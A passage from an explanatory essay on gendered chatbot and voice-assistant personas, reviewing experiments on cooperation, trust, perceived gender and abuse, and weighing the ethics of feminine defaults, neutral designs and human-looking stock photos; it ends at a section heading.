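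Seeming more human also helps a chatbot less than one might expect. It did not make users trust Schimmelpfennig's chatbot more, and it led angry customers to give Crolic's chatbot lower star ratings. A female name that makes a chatbot seem more human may have the same results.

### A game with labelled partners

In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) measured behaviour by recruiting 402 people in the United Kingdom to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation. Two players choose at the same time, without consulting each other, whether to "go team" or "go solo". The study's 2024 preprint lists 70 points each if both go team, 30 each if both go solo, and 100 for a player who goes solo while the other goes team. The player who goes team alone gets nothing in the version of the game that Karpus used in related research,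 which the table follows.

| | Partner goes team | Partner goes solo |
|---|---|---|
| You go team | You 70, partner 70 | You 0, partner 100 |
| You go solo | You 100, partner 0 | You 30, partner 30 |

Going solo earns more whatever the partner does: 100 points instead of 70 if the partner cooperates, and 30 instead of nothing if the partner doesn't. But if both players reason this way, they get 30 each instead of the 70 each they would have got by cooperating.

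The choice to go solo doesn't show whether a player acted out of greed or fear, so the researchers asked participants to predict what their partner would do. A player who goes solo while expecting cooperation is exploiting the partner, while one who does so because they expect the partner to go solo too is acting out of distrust.

Before each choice, an icon and a line of text described the partner as a human or an AI bot, and as female, male, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. Participants met a new partner each time and knew nothing else about them. They cooperated at these rates:

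| Partner's label | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Does not identify with a gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |

Participants cooperated with female-labelled bots almost 15 percentage points more often than with male-labelled ones. The size of this gap is striking because a bot's gender label gave them no useful information about how it would behave. Women in this experiment cooperated somewhat more than men, so participants had some reason to expect more cooperation from a woman, but they treated the labels on bots as if the same difference applied.

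The reasons for going solo also differed by the partner's gender. Bazazi and colleagues report that, counting humans and bots together, exploitation accounted for 48.6% of the decisions to go solo against female partners and distrust for the other 51.4%. Against male partners, exploitation accounted for 18.4% and distrust for 81.6%.

These figures leave out everybody who cooperated, so they are easy to misread. As a share of all decisions, participants exploited female partners about 20% of the time and male partners about 11%. They chose not to cooperate out of distrust about 21% of the time with female partners and 49% with male ones. A female label therefore increased both cooperation and exploitation, because people mostly expected a "female" partner to cooperate and some took advantage of that.

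Participants cooperated with bots nearly as often as with humans (47.8% against 50.7%), but exploitation made up 41.1% of their decisions to go solo against bots and 29.9% of those against humans. They exploited female-labelled bots more than any other partner. They also cooperated significantly less with female-labelled bots than with women (55.0% against 62.2%). This evidence is weaker because it was the only significant difference in four comparisons, and chance would produce at least one that clear roughly one time in seven.

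The paper's summary states that participants also distrusted male-labelled bots more than men. The detailed results don't support this, since participants went solo out of distrust most often against human men. The university's own account, LMU's *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025), more accurately describes the distrust of male bots and of men as similar.

In the same account, Karpus says designers face a dilemma because humanlike features can encourage people to cooperate with AI but may also carry gender biases over to it. The experiment provides better evidence for the biases than for the increase in cooperation. Every bot had a label about gender, and even "does not identify with a gender" is a description that people normally apply to a person. Without an unlabelled bot for comparison, we can't tell whether gender increased cooperation, and Bazazi and colleagues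 acknowledge that this needs another experiment.

Few chatbot users face a choice like the one in the game. The closest everyday case is when an organisation depends on the user's honesty, such as when an insurer's assistant asks how a phone got broken. If the result carried over, customers might be more willing to deal with "Sophie" than with "Thomas", and also more willing to take advantage of her. But the result comes from a single choice between two buttons, so applying it to customers is a large extrapolation. The label may also matter less to people who use the same assistant every month, because they learn how it behaves.

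### Ratings of chatbots for money and well-being

Finance has a masculine reputation, so a bank is a good place to test the fit hypothesis. Roozen, Raedts and colleagues (2025) showed 420 people aged 18 to 75 either a male or a female financial chatbot. People considered the male chatbot more competent and were more willing to consult it. Participants' knowledge of AI and sensitivity to gender issues significantly influenced these results.

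The fit hypothesis predicts this outcome, but a general belief that men are more competent would also explain it. Roozen and colleagues suggest that banks could use such findings to match a chatbot's gender to customers' expectations. A bank should be cautious about that advice even before it considers the ethics. Participants looked at a chatbot and stated an intention, which is a weak guide to whether a customer with a question about a loan would leave the chat because the assistant had a woman's name.

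If a stereotype of competence helps a male chatbot in finance, a stereotype of warmth ought to help a female one in a caring role. Helme-Guizon, Broyer and colleagues (2026) studied such a role in *Beyond Gender Stereotypes*, using well-being chatbots. In their first study, 297 people saw a screenshot of a chatbot with a welcome message. The chatbots differed only in having a man's name and avatar or a woman's. In the second study, 474 people talked with a working chatbot that recommended exercises.

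Participants in both studies correctly identified the chatbot's gender, but giving it a woman's name and picture made no significant difference to how warm or competent they considered it, to their attitude towards it or to their intention to use it. People who rated the chatbot as warmer or more competent trusted it more, and those who trusted it more were more likely to want to use it.

The same researchers had published a short report, *Warm Her, competent Him* (2025), in which 474 people talked with a male or female well-being chatbot. They found no effect of the chatbot's gender on communality, which is close to warmth, or on agency, which is close to competence. The number of participants and the set-up match the second study of 2026, so this is most likely the same experiment reported twice rather than a third result.

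Helme-Guizon and colleagues had predicted no difference between the two chatbots, and they note that a 2024 study of healthcare chatbots is consistent with this. But a real difference may fail to reach statistical significance. If the 474 participants were split evenly between the two chatbots, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. A large effect is therefore unlikely in this setting, but a small one remains possible.

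### Why the results differ

Gender may have mattered in the Prisoner's Dilemma and not in the conversations because people had different amounts of other information. In the game they had only the label to go on, while users of the exercise chatbot could judge it by its advice. This doesn't explain the first well-being study, where people saw little more than a name, a picture and a greeting and still rated the two chatbots alike.

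The choice of measure probably accounts for more. People who fill in a questionnaire have time to notice a stereotype and correct for it, and many would be embarrassed to rate a chatbot less competent because it has a woman's name. A player who has to choose between two buttons reveals an expectation without stating it. Nass's participants likewise denied holding stereotypes that showed in their ratings.

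The findings from the game and the well-being studies may also both be true of the same assistant. Nobody asked the players how warm the female bot seemed, and the well-being researchers asked for opinions but gave users no chance to exploit the chatbot. Users could rate "Sophie" and "Thomas" identically and still be quicker to take advantage of Sophie. Roozen's participants complicate this explanation, however, because they openly expressed a preference on a questionnaire.

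Roozen's results most plausibly differ from Helme-Guizon's because the chatbots had different tasks. Both teams relied on ratings of a male or a female chatbot, but one chatbot dealt with money and the other with well-being. Exercise advice may also be a poor test of the feminine half of the fit hypothesis. Caring for somebody's well-being has feminine associations, but sport has masculine ones. Fadaei and colleagues cite American figures showing that men spend more time each day on sport and exercise than women do. These associations could cancel out, so a chatbot that listened to people's worries would be a clearer test.

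A text label can be changed from "male" to "female" without altering anything else, but photographs of a man and a woman also differ in age, expression, clothing and attractiveness. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), for example, people rated the femininity of male, female and neutral faces for an AI manager, in versions meant to look more or less competent. The male face meant to look more competent scored 2.69 and the less competent-looking male face scored 5.16. The female faces scored 7.08 and 7.50.

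Changing how capable a man's face looked had therefore also changed how masculine it looked. A company that compares one photograph of a woman with one of a man could easily mistake the effect of a confident expression for an effect of gender. It would need several photographs of each to separate the two effects.

The effect of a chatbot's gender may also depend on the user's country. Karpus and other colleagues compared Japan with the United States in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), using the same kind of game without varying gender. In the United States, 49% of participants cooperated with humans and 36% with AI agents. In Japan the figures were 41% and 42%. If people in different countries differ this much in whether they treat a machine like a person, they may also differ in how far they apply gender stereotypes to machines. Bazazi's participants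 all lived in the United Kingdom, so their results can't show whether this is true.

The user's own gender made some difference in Bazazi's experiment. Women cooperated with bots about as often as with people (51.9% and 52.9%), while men cooperated less with bots (42.7% against 47.9%), mainly because they exploited them more. Both men and women favoured the female-labelled bot:

| Participants | With female-labelled bots | With male-labelled bots |
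|---|---|---|
| Women | 61% | 44% |
| Men | 48% | 36% |

The gap is slightly wider among women, but the researchers found no significant difference in how men and women responded to a bot's gender. This experiment therefore gives organisations little reason to show female customers a woman and male customers a man. Helme-Guizon and colleagues list matching users and chatbots by gender as a question for future research.

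Roozen's finding about AI knowledge and gender sensitivity suggests some customers respond to a chatbot's gender much more than others do. If one group prefers a female chatbot and another a male one, a study that reports only the average may find no overall effect.

### Genders that users and grammar supply

Giving an assistant no gender may not avoid these effects, because users may still assign it one. *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021) examined the pronouns people use for three voice assistants. People mostly called Alexa and Siri "she", even though Siri also offered male voices. They most often called Google Assistant "it", although its default voice was female and its answers were the most humanlike of the three. The researchers think the likely reason is that "Google Assistant" is not a person's name.

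This comparison comes from real use, not an experiment, and the products differ in many other ways. Still, a team could try changing the name first, since replacing "Sophie" with "Help" may do more to remove the assistant's gender than choosing a different voice.

Bazazi and colleagues cite research finding that people typically see ChatGPT as male, but see it as female when researchers emphasise abilities such as emotional support. Here people inferred the gender from the job, whereas the fit hypothesis concerns which job suits a given gender.

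How many people see a chatbot as gendered depends partly on whether they can answer "none". *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults. Among those who used chatbots at least once a week, 46.6% considered them ungendered, 25.1% thought they seemed more male than female, and 15.7% more female than male. More people chose male than female, as the ChatGPT research would suggest.

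Those people mostly typed and read, and only about one in eight made substantial use of voice replies. When they used a voice, 34.4% reported a female one, 26.9% a male one, 28.3% both and 7.5% a gender-neutral one. Someone may therefore think of a chatbot as "it" while reading its answers but hear a female voice when it speaks.

Fadaei and colleagues examined how much gender people perceive in writing alone. In October 2026 they had 1,060 American adults each hold five three-minute text conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. Participants knew from the start that they were talking with AI. Before each conversation, the researchers instructed the model to write in one of seven ways, from "very masculine" (0) through "neither masculine nor feminine" (3) to "very feminine" (6). Participants then rated the conversation on the same scale without knowing the instruction.

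People's ratings followed the instructions, but they judged the most masculine and most feminine versions to be closer to the middle than the labels implied. Under the feminine instructions, the models wrote longer replies with exclamations such as "aww" and endearments such as "sweetie". Under the masculine ones, they were brief and direct. Some participants described the feminine style as warm, others as annoying or infantilising. The masculine style seemed logical to some and rude to others.

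When the chatbot was instructed to be neither masculine nor feminine, its average rating was 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of 3. The shift is small, but it agrees with the research on ChatGPT and with other studies that Fadaei and colleagues cite on chatbots designed to be neutral. Fadaei and colleagues suggest that people may treat masculinity as the default, so that a style without feminine signals seems slightly male. They also warn against treating 2.73 as the natural rating of a chatbot without instructions, since a model told to write neutrally may not write as it normally would.

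The topic affected these ratings too. Participants rated conversations about sport as the most masculine and conversations about relationships as the least, particularly when the instruction was masculine. One participant rated a "very feminine" partner as slightly masculine because its knowledge of mixed martial arts sounded "like my husband or brother". Customers might therefore perceive the same unnamed assistant as more masculine in a sports shop than in a counselling service.

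When the instruction was near the middle of the scale, women rated the models as more masculine than men did, although the difference for the neutral instruction was only just statistically significant. In the 2023 study of voice assistants, women also rated the voices as more masculine than men did. Listeners thought that study's ambiguous voice leaned masculine, rating it 3.93 on a scale where 3 was the midpoint and 5 was masculine. A team that wants a neutral voice or style should therefore have both men and women judge it, because the designers' impression may not match either group's.

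In English, a chatbot can say "I can help" without indicating a gender. This is harder in languages such as Japanese, which has several words for "I", some of which suggest a man and others a woman. *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) reports that changing only this word, with no name, picture or description, made ChatGPT seem masculine, feminine or neither in both regions where the researchers tested it. A company that translates its assistant into Japanese has to choose one of these words or leave the choice to the model.

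In Urdu, a woman who writes "I can" ends the verb differently from a man, so even a short offer of help can reveal the speaker's gender. Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Around Stigma*, describe how this affected a chatbot for menstrual health in Pakistan. They designed it with 30 young women at a college in Lahore, where the school curriculum leaves out sexual and reproductive health and many families consider the subject shameful. The chatbot ran on WhatsApp, used a language model with material checked by medical experts, and could write in Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters).

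Thirteen women used the chatbot for two weeks and sent 403 messages. Its feminine verb forms made it seem female, which made one user more comfortable asking it questions. Shahnawaz and colleagues connect such reactions with purdah, the religious and cultural practice of concealment that shaped how comfortable participants felt raising intimate matters. With so few users and no masculine version for comparison, the study can't measure how much the verb forms contributed, but it documents a reason for wanting a female assistant that the experiments with banks and games could not have found.

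This reason also differs from the fit hypothesis, because it doesn't depend on believing that women are warmer or know more about health. The user cared whether she was discussing her body with a man or a woman, and she applied the same distinction to software. A masculine verb ending might have been enough to make her end the conversation, however good the medical advice was. Anyone who deploys an assistant in a language like Urdu should decide which gendered forms it uses and check that it keeps to them, since a language model may otherwise switch between messages.

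## Whether a feminine default is wrong, and what neutral designs achieve

The user in Pakistan who felt more comfortable asking a feminine chatbot about menstrual health had a reason to want a woman's persona. Most organisations that call their assistant "Sophie" have no such reason and are following custom. Critics object to this custom on several grounds, only some of which depend on evidence about how assistants affect people.

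### How common feminine assistants are

In 2019, most of the 1,375 chatbots on the directory chatbots.org had a woman's name, a female-looking avatar and a description that treated them as female. Software produced this count by guessing the gender of each name and face and searching the descriptions for pronouns. Later researchers put the feminine share at around 77%. The preference for female designs was particularly clear in customer service, sales and conversations about a brand. Each chatbot counts once, however many people use it, so these figures describe what organisations build better than what most people use.

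*State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022) reports a newer count of 100 conversational systems, in which female ones again outnumbered male ones. Some companies outside the West also give their chatbots female personas. *Gendered Meanings in AI-Mediated Customer Communication* (Fitranisa and Ramadhiansyah, 2026) describes two in Indonesia, the mobile operator Telkomsel's Veronika and Bank Mandiri's MITA.

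ChatGPT, the best-known general assistant, doesn't fit this pattern. In Verasight's *Most Americans say ChatGPT has no gender* (2025), a survey of 1,000 American adults, 82% said it had no gender, 7% that it was female and 5% that it was male. The objections to a feminine default therefore apply mainly to voice assistants and customer-service chatbots, which are also the most likely to be shown with a stock photograph of a woman.

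### UNESCO's report and the objections

UNESCO made the best-known case against the default in its 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could*. The title is Siri's former reply to users who called it a slut. UN News' *Are robots sexist?* explains that UNESCO traced the problem to development teams with hardly any women; women made up 12% of AI researchers and 6% of software developers. UNESCO asked companies to stop making assistants female by default and to program them to discourage gendered insults. It also wanted more women and girls to gain advanced technical skills.

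The staffing figures don't prove that teams with more women would have chosen differently. Amazon says it picked Alexa's voice by testing several on customers, and a mixed team could have run the same test and accepted the same result.

Critics often make several objections together, although each needs different support:

| Objection | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The assistant expresses a demeaning view of women's work | People can reasonably read the persona as a statement about women, and making that statement is wrong in itself |
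| It teaches users to link women with service | Using the assistant changes how people think of women or treat them |
| It invites abuse and then tolerates it | A woman's persona attracts more abuse than another would, the assistant lets it pass, and this matters even though nobody can hurt software |
| It profits from a stereotype | The persona benefits the company because users hold the stereotype, and benefiting in that way is unfair |

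### The expressive argument

The expressive argument against feminine assistants is that they are insulting, so it doesn't depend on measured harm. Similarly, readers can call a firm's brochure insulting if it shows men giving advice and women only fetching coffee, without proving that anybody hired fewer women after seeing it.

According to MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study*, UNESCO said that assistants with female voices signal that women are docile helpers, always available and without any will of their own. In *The Smart Wife* (2020), Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy compare voice assistants and other home devices to a traditional housewife and call for a feminist redesign. In University of Technology Sydney's *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026), the law professor Ramona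 Vijeyarasa writes that IBM gave a male voice to Watson for Oncology, a system for helping doctors, while assistants that set timers and play music usually sound like women.

Some customers, not only academics, read the personas critically. Fitranisa and Ramadhiansyah interviewed four Indonesians who had used feminine chatbots from banks and telephone companies. One woman said the feminine personas reflected how strongly people still associate service roles with women. Another said the chatbot's gender didn't matter if it solved her problem, and a man thought female chatbots suited the work because they seemed friendlier and more patient. Four interviews are too few to show how common each view is.

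Critics of a feminine default object mainly to the obedience of the persona. Associated Press (2019) quotes UNESCO's description of assistants as "servile, obedient and unfailingly polite", even towards users who harass them. A woman in a call centre can refuse a request, report a caller and go home after her shift. A persona that combines a woman's name with total compliance therefore associates women with obedience in a way that a photograph of a real employee doesn't. Defenders can reply that customer service is respectable work, and that anyone who finds it insulting to show a woman doing it must look down on the job. This reply has some force, but it doesn't address the complaint about obedience.

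The assistant's manner matters as much as its gender. A "Sophie" that giggles at an insult is very offensive, while few people would object to one that tells customers where their parcel is and declines to discuss anything else.

The argument is also harder to apply to one organisation than to an industry, because much of the message comes from repetition. A florist with a single feminine chatbot adds almost nothing to the pattern, although the pattern is made up entirely of such decisions. A company with several assistants can convey the message on its own if it gives the booking clerk a woman's face and the investment adviser a man's.

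### Whether assistants change how people see women

UNESCO also made causal claims. Saniye Gülser Corat, its director for gender equality, told UN News that the assistants' built-in subservience influences how people speak to female voices and provides a model for how women respond to requests. *Alexa, Google, Siri* contends that young, subservient female personas can lead to misogynistic behaviour in the real world, especially as assistants become more humanlike. Vijeyarasa warns that abuse of assistants may carry over into offline life. None of the three sources measured these effects.

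The claim needs each of these steps to hold:

1. A user gets used to ordering a feminine assistant about, or comes to associate women with taking orders.
2. The habit or the association carries over from software to women.
3. The change is large enough to matter beside family, work, films and everything else that shapes people's attitudes.

Experiments better support an influence in the opposite direction, with people applying their ideas about women to machines. Nass's participants judged computers by stereotypes about men and women, and Bazazi's players exploited female-labelled bots more than male-labelled ones. These results don't show that people also carry ideas from machines back to women, but they make it more plausible, because somebody who hears a voice as female has already put it in the same category as women.

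Records of abusive messages can't settle whether a feminine default is wrong, because they show what people say to a chatbot, not how they treat women. A user who harasses a chatbot may have picked up the habit from using it, or may have already been harassing women for years.

A direct test would randomly assign households a masculine or a feminine assistant for several months. Researchers would then measure how household members judged or treated women in service jobs, without mentioning the assistant. The study would have to be very large, because the effect could be too small for most experiments to detect. Such an effect could still add up, since Vijeyarasa puts the number of voice assistants in the world at more than 8 billion in 2024, but the number of devices is not evidence that the effect exists.

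A company that defends its feminine assistant by citing the lack of proven harm answers only the causal argument. The expressive argument doesn't depend on whether the assistant changes anyone's attitudes.

### Abuse by the persona's gender

The claim that feminine assistants attract more abuse has the most evidence. Brahnam and De Angeli (2012), in *Gender affordances of conversational agents*, analysed people's conversations with nine chatbots: three with male bodies, three with female bodies, one male and one female without bodies, and a robot. They searched the logs using a purpose-built dictionary of sexual slang and derogatory terms. People swore more at the female-presenting chatbots and gave them more sexual attention, both open and implied. The chatbot's gender affected the style of the conversations more than their subjects.

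*The Effect of Visual Gender on Abuse in Conversation with ECAs* (2012) compared female, male and androgynous versions of a character that students taught in a maths game. Students abused the female version most, the androgynous one less and the male one least. Few asked the androgynous character whether it was a boy or a girl.

*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) examined conversations with three publicly used systems. Alana, a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa devices, had a female name and voice. A text version of ELIZA had a female name but no voice, and CarbonBot, which tried to persuade people to buy carbon offsets for their flights, had no sign of gender. Eight gender studies students labelled 6,837 messages. About 40% of the abuse they found was sexual harassment, 19% was sexist, and 92% was aimed at the system itself.

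Alana received significantly more sexual and sexist abuse than ELIZA and the chatbot that sold carbon offsets, which received more insults about intelligence. Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest that a name alone may not be enough to set off strong stereotyping. ELIZA's results give that idea some support, since it also has a woman's name, but the systems differed in much more than gender. People spoke to Alana, mostly at home, in 2017 and 2018, and typed to ELIZA between 2002 and 2007. A therapist, a talkative companion and a seller of carbon offsets also invite different remarks.

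Vijeyarasa cites a 2023 experiment in which 18% of users' interactions with a female-looking agent focused on sex, compared with 10% for a male-looking one and 2% for a genderless robot. If those figures hold generally, switching from a female to a male persona would remove less than half of the sexual interactions, and switching to a genderless robot would remove most of them.

Estimates of how often people abuse assistants vary widely. Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases* reports that UNESCO conservatively estimated that 5% of interactions were sexually explicit. Vijeyarasa mentions studies with ranges from 10% to 44%, and up to 50% for verbal abuse. She also reports that the Brazilian bank Bradesco counted 95,000 sexually harassing messages to its feminine chatbot in one year, but the rate can't be calculated without the total number of messages.

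CarbonBot provides the most useful figure for a business because Cercas Curry and colleagues labelled every one of its messages. They picked their samples from Alana and ELIZA partly by searching for offensive words, which inflates the share of abuse. About 6.7% of the CarbonBot labels were abusive, so an organisation should expect some abuse even if its chatbot has no gender.

The charge that assistants tolerate abuse was fair in the 2010s. Researchers collected 689 replies that different assistants gave to sexual harassment and found that many played along. Dezeen reports that Apple changed the Siri reply quoted in UNESCO's title after the news site Quartz investigated such replies in 2017, so the example was already out of date when the report appeared. Vijeyarasa objects that many developers still rely on evasions such as "Hmm, I'm not sure what you meant by that question". Such evasions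 are dull but not flirtatious, and a company can replace them without changing the assistant's persona.

One alternative is to keep the woman's persona but have the assistant challenge abuse instead of submitting to it. In ISPR's *Can feminist robots challenge our biases?* (2022), a researcher describes an experiment in Sweden on whether people would find a female robot more credible and appealing if it challenged sexist abuse instead of apologising or refusing to respond. This approach may not work equally well with every audience. *The design of neutrality* (Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026) cites a study of 400 people in which female robots lost credibility, particularly among men, when they argued against stereotypes about women.

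People also disagree about whether abusing a chatbot matters at all. When users manipulated the South Korean chatbot Luda into acting as an obedient "sex slave", some people in online forums called it a crime without a victim. They were right that the software suffered nothing, so any objection has to rest on what the exchange expresses about women or on its effect on users or other people who come across it. For example, a human agent who takes over a chat, and who may well be a woman, may have to read everything the customer wrote to "Sophie".

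### Profit and users' preferences

Companies usually defend feminine assistants by saying that users want them, and some evidence supports this. Reina and colleagues cite research in which people trusted assistants more when they perceived them as female rather than male, particularly for instructions about medicines. In another study they cite, shoppers judged male robots more harshly than female ones for making mistakes, so a feminine design might benefit a company whose chatbot often fails.

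Critics can use this defence in their own argument. If customers forgive "Sophie" because they expect women to be kind, or expect her to put up with them, the company is benefiting from the stereotype. Pinelli, Sarda and Bry tested such expectations directly in *How Can I Help You?*. Participants thought that a chatbot should be more feminine in stereotypically female situations and more masculine in stereotypically male ones, so they wanted the persona to match the stereotype rather than always be feminine.

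Even if customers prefer a chatbot with a woman's name, that may not be a good reason to give it one. Few people would let a hotel hire only women as receptionists because guests preferred them, though the comparison is imperfect because no man loses a job when a chatbot gets a woman's name.

Users also prefer female chatbots less consistently than defenders of the default assume. Helme-Guizon and colleagues found no difference between male and female well-being chatbots. Silvervarg, Haake and Gulz found that students preferred an androgynous character to both a female and a male one. In *The Effect of the Visual Gender of an Embodied Agent*, 208 young teenagers in the United States and South Korea also felt more positive about an androgynous character than about a gendered one. Schoolchildren's preferences in learning software may not carry over to adults using a banking chatbot, but they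 are evidence against the belief that users always want a woman.

The profit objection and the appeal to preference therefore both depend on whether the feminine persona attracts customers. A company that attracts them through a stereotype has a business reason to use the persona, but it also has to justify profiting from the stereotype. If the persona attracts nobody, the company isn't profiting from it but has no commercial reason to keep it.

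### When a woman's persona has value

For *Beyond or within the binary?*, Lai and Tang (2026) interviewed 12 young people in China who used AI systems every day. Most said they felt safer with a feminine assistant when talking about emotional matters. Two participants gave reasons that don't depend on wanting a servant. A lesbian participant thought of all these systems as female because she found it easier to open up to girls, and a gay man trusted feminine ones more for a similar reason.

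A user can value a feminine assistant and still object that the industry offers few alternatives. The same lesbian participant also described a "vicious cycle" in which society expects women to be empathetic, companies give chatbots female personas because of that expectation, and the personas then strengthen it.

Vijeyarasa, one of the firmest critics of the feminine default, accepts that feminine assistants can still advance women's rights, and mentions chatbots in Kenya that improved young people's access to information about sexual and reproductive health. Reasons like these can justify a woman's persona on a service that people use for private problems, but they do little to justify one on a parcel-tracking page.

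Replacing "Sophie" with "Thomas" might attract less abuse, but it would do nothing to correct the idea that men are the experts. Lai and Tang's participants tended to hear structured, detached answers as masculine authority, and one compared such replies to a lecture from a paternalistic male adviser. If every assistant were male, none would portray a woman taking orders, but users would get every machine's explanation from a male persona.

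### Whether neutral faces are seen as neutral

Neutral design seems to avoid both messages. Reina and colleagues tested it with 359 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland (120 men, 119 women and 120 non-binary people, whom most studies leave out). The researchers said they were developing a virtual assistant and showed each participant nine computer-generated faces, three feminine, three masculine and three neutral. Participants rated each face's agency (for example, whether it could lead or make decisions), communion (whether it could be kind or show compassion), likeability and attractiveness, and how willing they were to interact with it.

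The gender of the face made no significant difference to any of these ratings. Participants didn't see the masculine faces as better leaders or the feminine ones as kinder, and the neutral faces did neither better nor worse. The large differences were between groups of participants:

| Average rating of all nine faces | Women | Men | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (1 to 7) | 4.41 | 4.52 | 3.26 |
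| Communion (1 to 7) | 4.16 | 4.36 | 3.15 |
| Willingness to interact (1 to 7) | 4.20 | 4.52 | 2.77 |
| Likeability (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.38 | 2.73 |
| Attractiveness (0 to 100) | 49.69 | 52.76 | 28.09 |

Non-binary participants did not favour the neutral faces, although the researchers had predicted they would. They rated every kind of face lower than the men and women did. They also scored much lower on most of the study's measures of prejudice about men and women, and when the analysis controlled for those scores, the gaps in agency, communion and likeability were no longer significant. Reina and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been rejecting the exercise of placing faces on a scale from masculine to feminine.

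A company can't conclude from the missing effect of gender that a photograph of a long-haired woman in a headset will affect people in the same way as a photograph of a man. The faces tested stopped at the forehead and had no hair, make-up or clothes, which convey much of the gender in a stock photograph. There were also only three faces of each kind, so one unusually likeable face could hide a difference.

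The experiment also doesn't establish that participants saw the neutral faces as neutral, because the researchers didn't ask them. They relied on an earlier study in which 30 people had judged the same nine faces. Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender*, reviewed research on the gender of artificial agents and found that a third of the studies likewise varied it without measuring what people perceived. They give the example of the robot Pepper, whose makers left its gender ambiguous but which people may see as a boy in Japan and a woman in the West.

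Reina and colleagues suspect that their participants saw all the faces as male by default. Their evidence is indirect. People who expressed more hostility towards men gave all the faces higher ratings, which the researchers connect with a stereotype of men as powerful. They also mention another possible explanation, that some people agree with most statements and rate most things highly. This fits better because it also explains why the same people found the faces more likeable.

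### Neutral voices and names

Designers have had partial success with neutral voices. Reina and colleagues describe Q, a voice that a group including Copenhagen Pride helped create. Its pitch lies where the typical male range (85 to 180 hertz) and female range (140 to 255 hertz) overlap. When 4,600 non-binary people judged it, about half couldn't tell its gender and the other half heard a man or a woman. A voice like this reduces the number of users who hear a woman taking orders, but some may still hear one.

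Other researchers developed a voice called Sam with the help of transgender and non-binary people. Non-binary listeners were more likely than others to prefer a non-binary voice. Reina and colleagues cite the developers' warning that mainstream users may at first find such voices strange or unintelligent. That reaction may partly fade as the voices become familiar, but a bank that adopts one today still has to deal with customers who aren't used to it.

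Surveys of chatbot users suggest that a product with an invented name and no portrait can seem genderless to many people, though not to all. In Verasight's American survey, only about one in eight people called ChatGPT male or female, whereas about four in ten regular users in the British survey thought chatbots seemed more like one or the other. The American question was about what people believed ChatGPT to be, and the British one was about their impressions. That difference may explain much of the gap, since someone can know that a program has no gender and still think it sounds like a man.

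### Rotating personas and user choice

Reina and colleagues recommend a range of gender-diverse faces that users can customise, instead of a single neutral one. Their experiment didn't include such faces, so the advice still needs testing.

An organisation could rotate personas, so that one visitor meets "Sophie" and the next meets "Thomas". Across all visitors, this breaks the link between women and service. Each visitor still meets only one persona, though, and the studies of abuse suggest that "Sophie" would receive more of it than "Thomas". Changing the persona between one customer's visits would be confusing, because someone returning to a complaint might think a different colleague had taken over.

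The other option is to let users decide. Lai and Tang's participants overwhelmingly rejected a fixed gender for AI and wanted one they could change. One had set Siri to a male voice to resist "the feminisation of service objects". Others told the assistant to call them "Master" or "Miss". User choice accommodates someone who wants a woman to talk to about her health, but also someone who wants a woman to order about. It answers the complaint about defaults better than the complaint about servility, because it only changes who makes the decision, from the company to the user.

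Offering a choice of persona also changes little if the company sets a feminine default and leaves the alternative in a menu. Siri offered male voices for years while most people kept calling it "she". A phone maker can avoid this by asking every new owner to pick a voice. A shop can't expect a visitor who wants a delivery date to choose a persona first, so nearly all customers will see the default.

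## Whether a stock photograph deceives users, and what they must be told

Visitors to a shop's website usually meet the default persona in a small window in the corner of the page. The window shows a smiling woman in a headset, the name "Sophie" and the greeting "Hi, how can I help?" People can mislead each other without stating anything false, and critics accuse the operator, the organisation that runs the chatbot, of doing so with the picture. Nothing in the window is false, since the woman exists, a company may call its software whatever it likes, and the software can often help.

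### The argument step by step

The accusation depends on five claims:

1. The photograph, the first name and the chat window together suggest that a person is answering.
2. Some users believe this.
3. The operator knows, or should know, that some of them will.
4. The operator gains from their mistake, for example because they buy more.
5. It is wrong to gain from a mistake that one has foreseeably caused and could easily correct.

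If all five hold, the operator is deceiving some of its customers, even if nobody at the company set out to.

It is hard to deny that a photograph of a woman wearing a headset suggests that she answers the messages. Many companies staff their live chat with employees, and those chat windows show the same kind of portrait, first name and greeting. A photograph of the same woman drinking coffee at the top of the home page would suggest nothing about who answers messages.

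The share of users who mistake a chatbot for a person probably varies a great deal between sites. In an experiment on persuasion reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of the 509 participants who saw no label correctly answered that they had talked with an AI chatbot. People in an experiment may have more reason to suspect software than a customer who clicks on a woman's portrait, so customers on a shop's website could be wrong more often. Even if customers were right in 98% of chats, a bank with a million chats a year would have 20,000 in which the customer was wrong or unsure.

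Foresight is easier to establish than intent. An operator that reads its chat logs will sooner or later find a message such as "Thanks Sophie, are you in the Leeds office?" After that, it can't claim not to know that some users think Sophie is a person, whatever it intended when it chose the picture.

It is less certain that operators gain when customers don't know they are talking to a chatbot. The ten-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found almost no increase in trust from humanlike design, but its participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, so it can't settle the question. The best evidence is a 2019 experiment with sales calls, in which telling customers that the caller was a machine sharply reduced purchases.

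Mistaking Sophie for a person often does no harm to a customer who gets the right delivery date. But a customer who thinks an employee has read a complaint may stop chasing it, and another may take "I'll make sure this gets sorted" as an employee's promise when no employee has seen the complaint. These customers lose something even if the operator gains nothing, in which case the operator's fault is closer to carelessness than to exploitation.

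### What a label can correct

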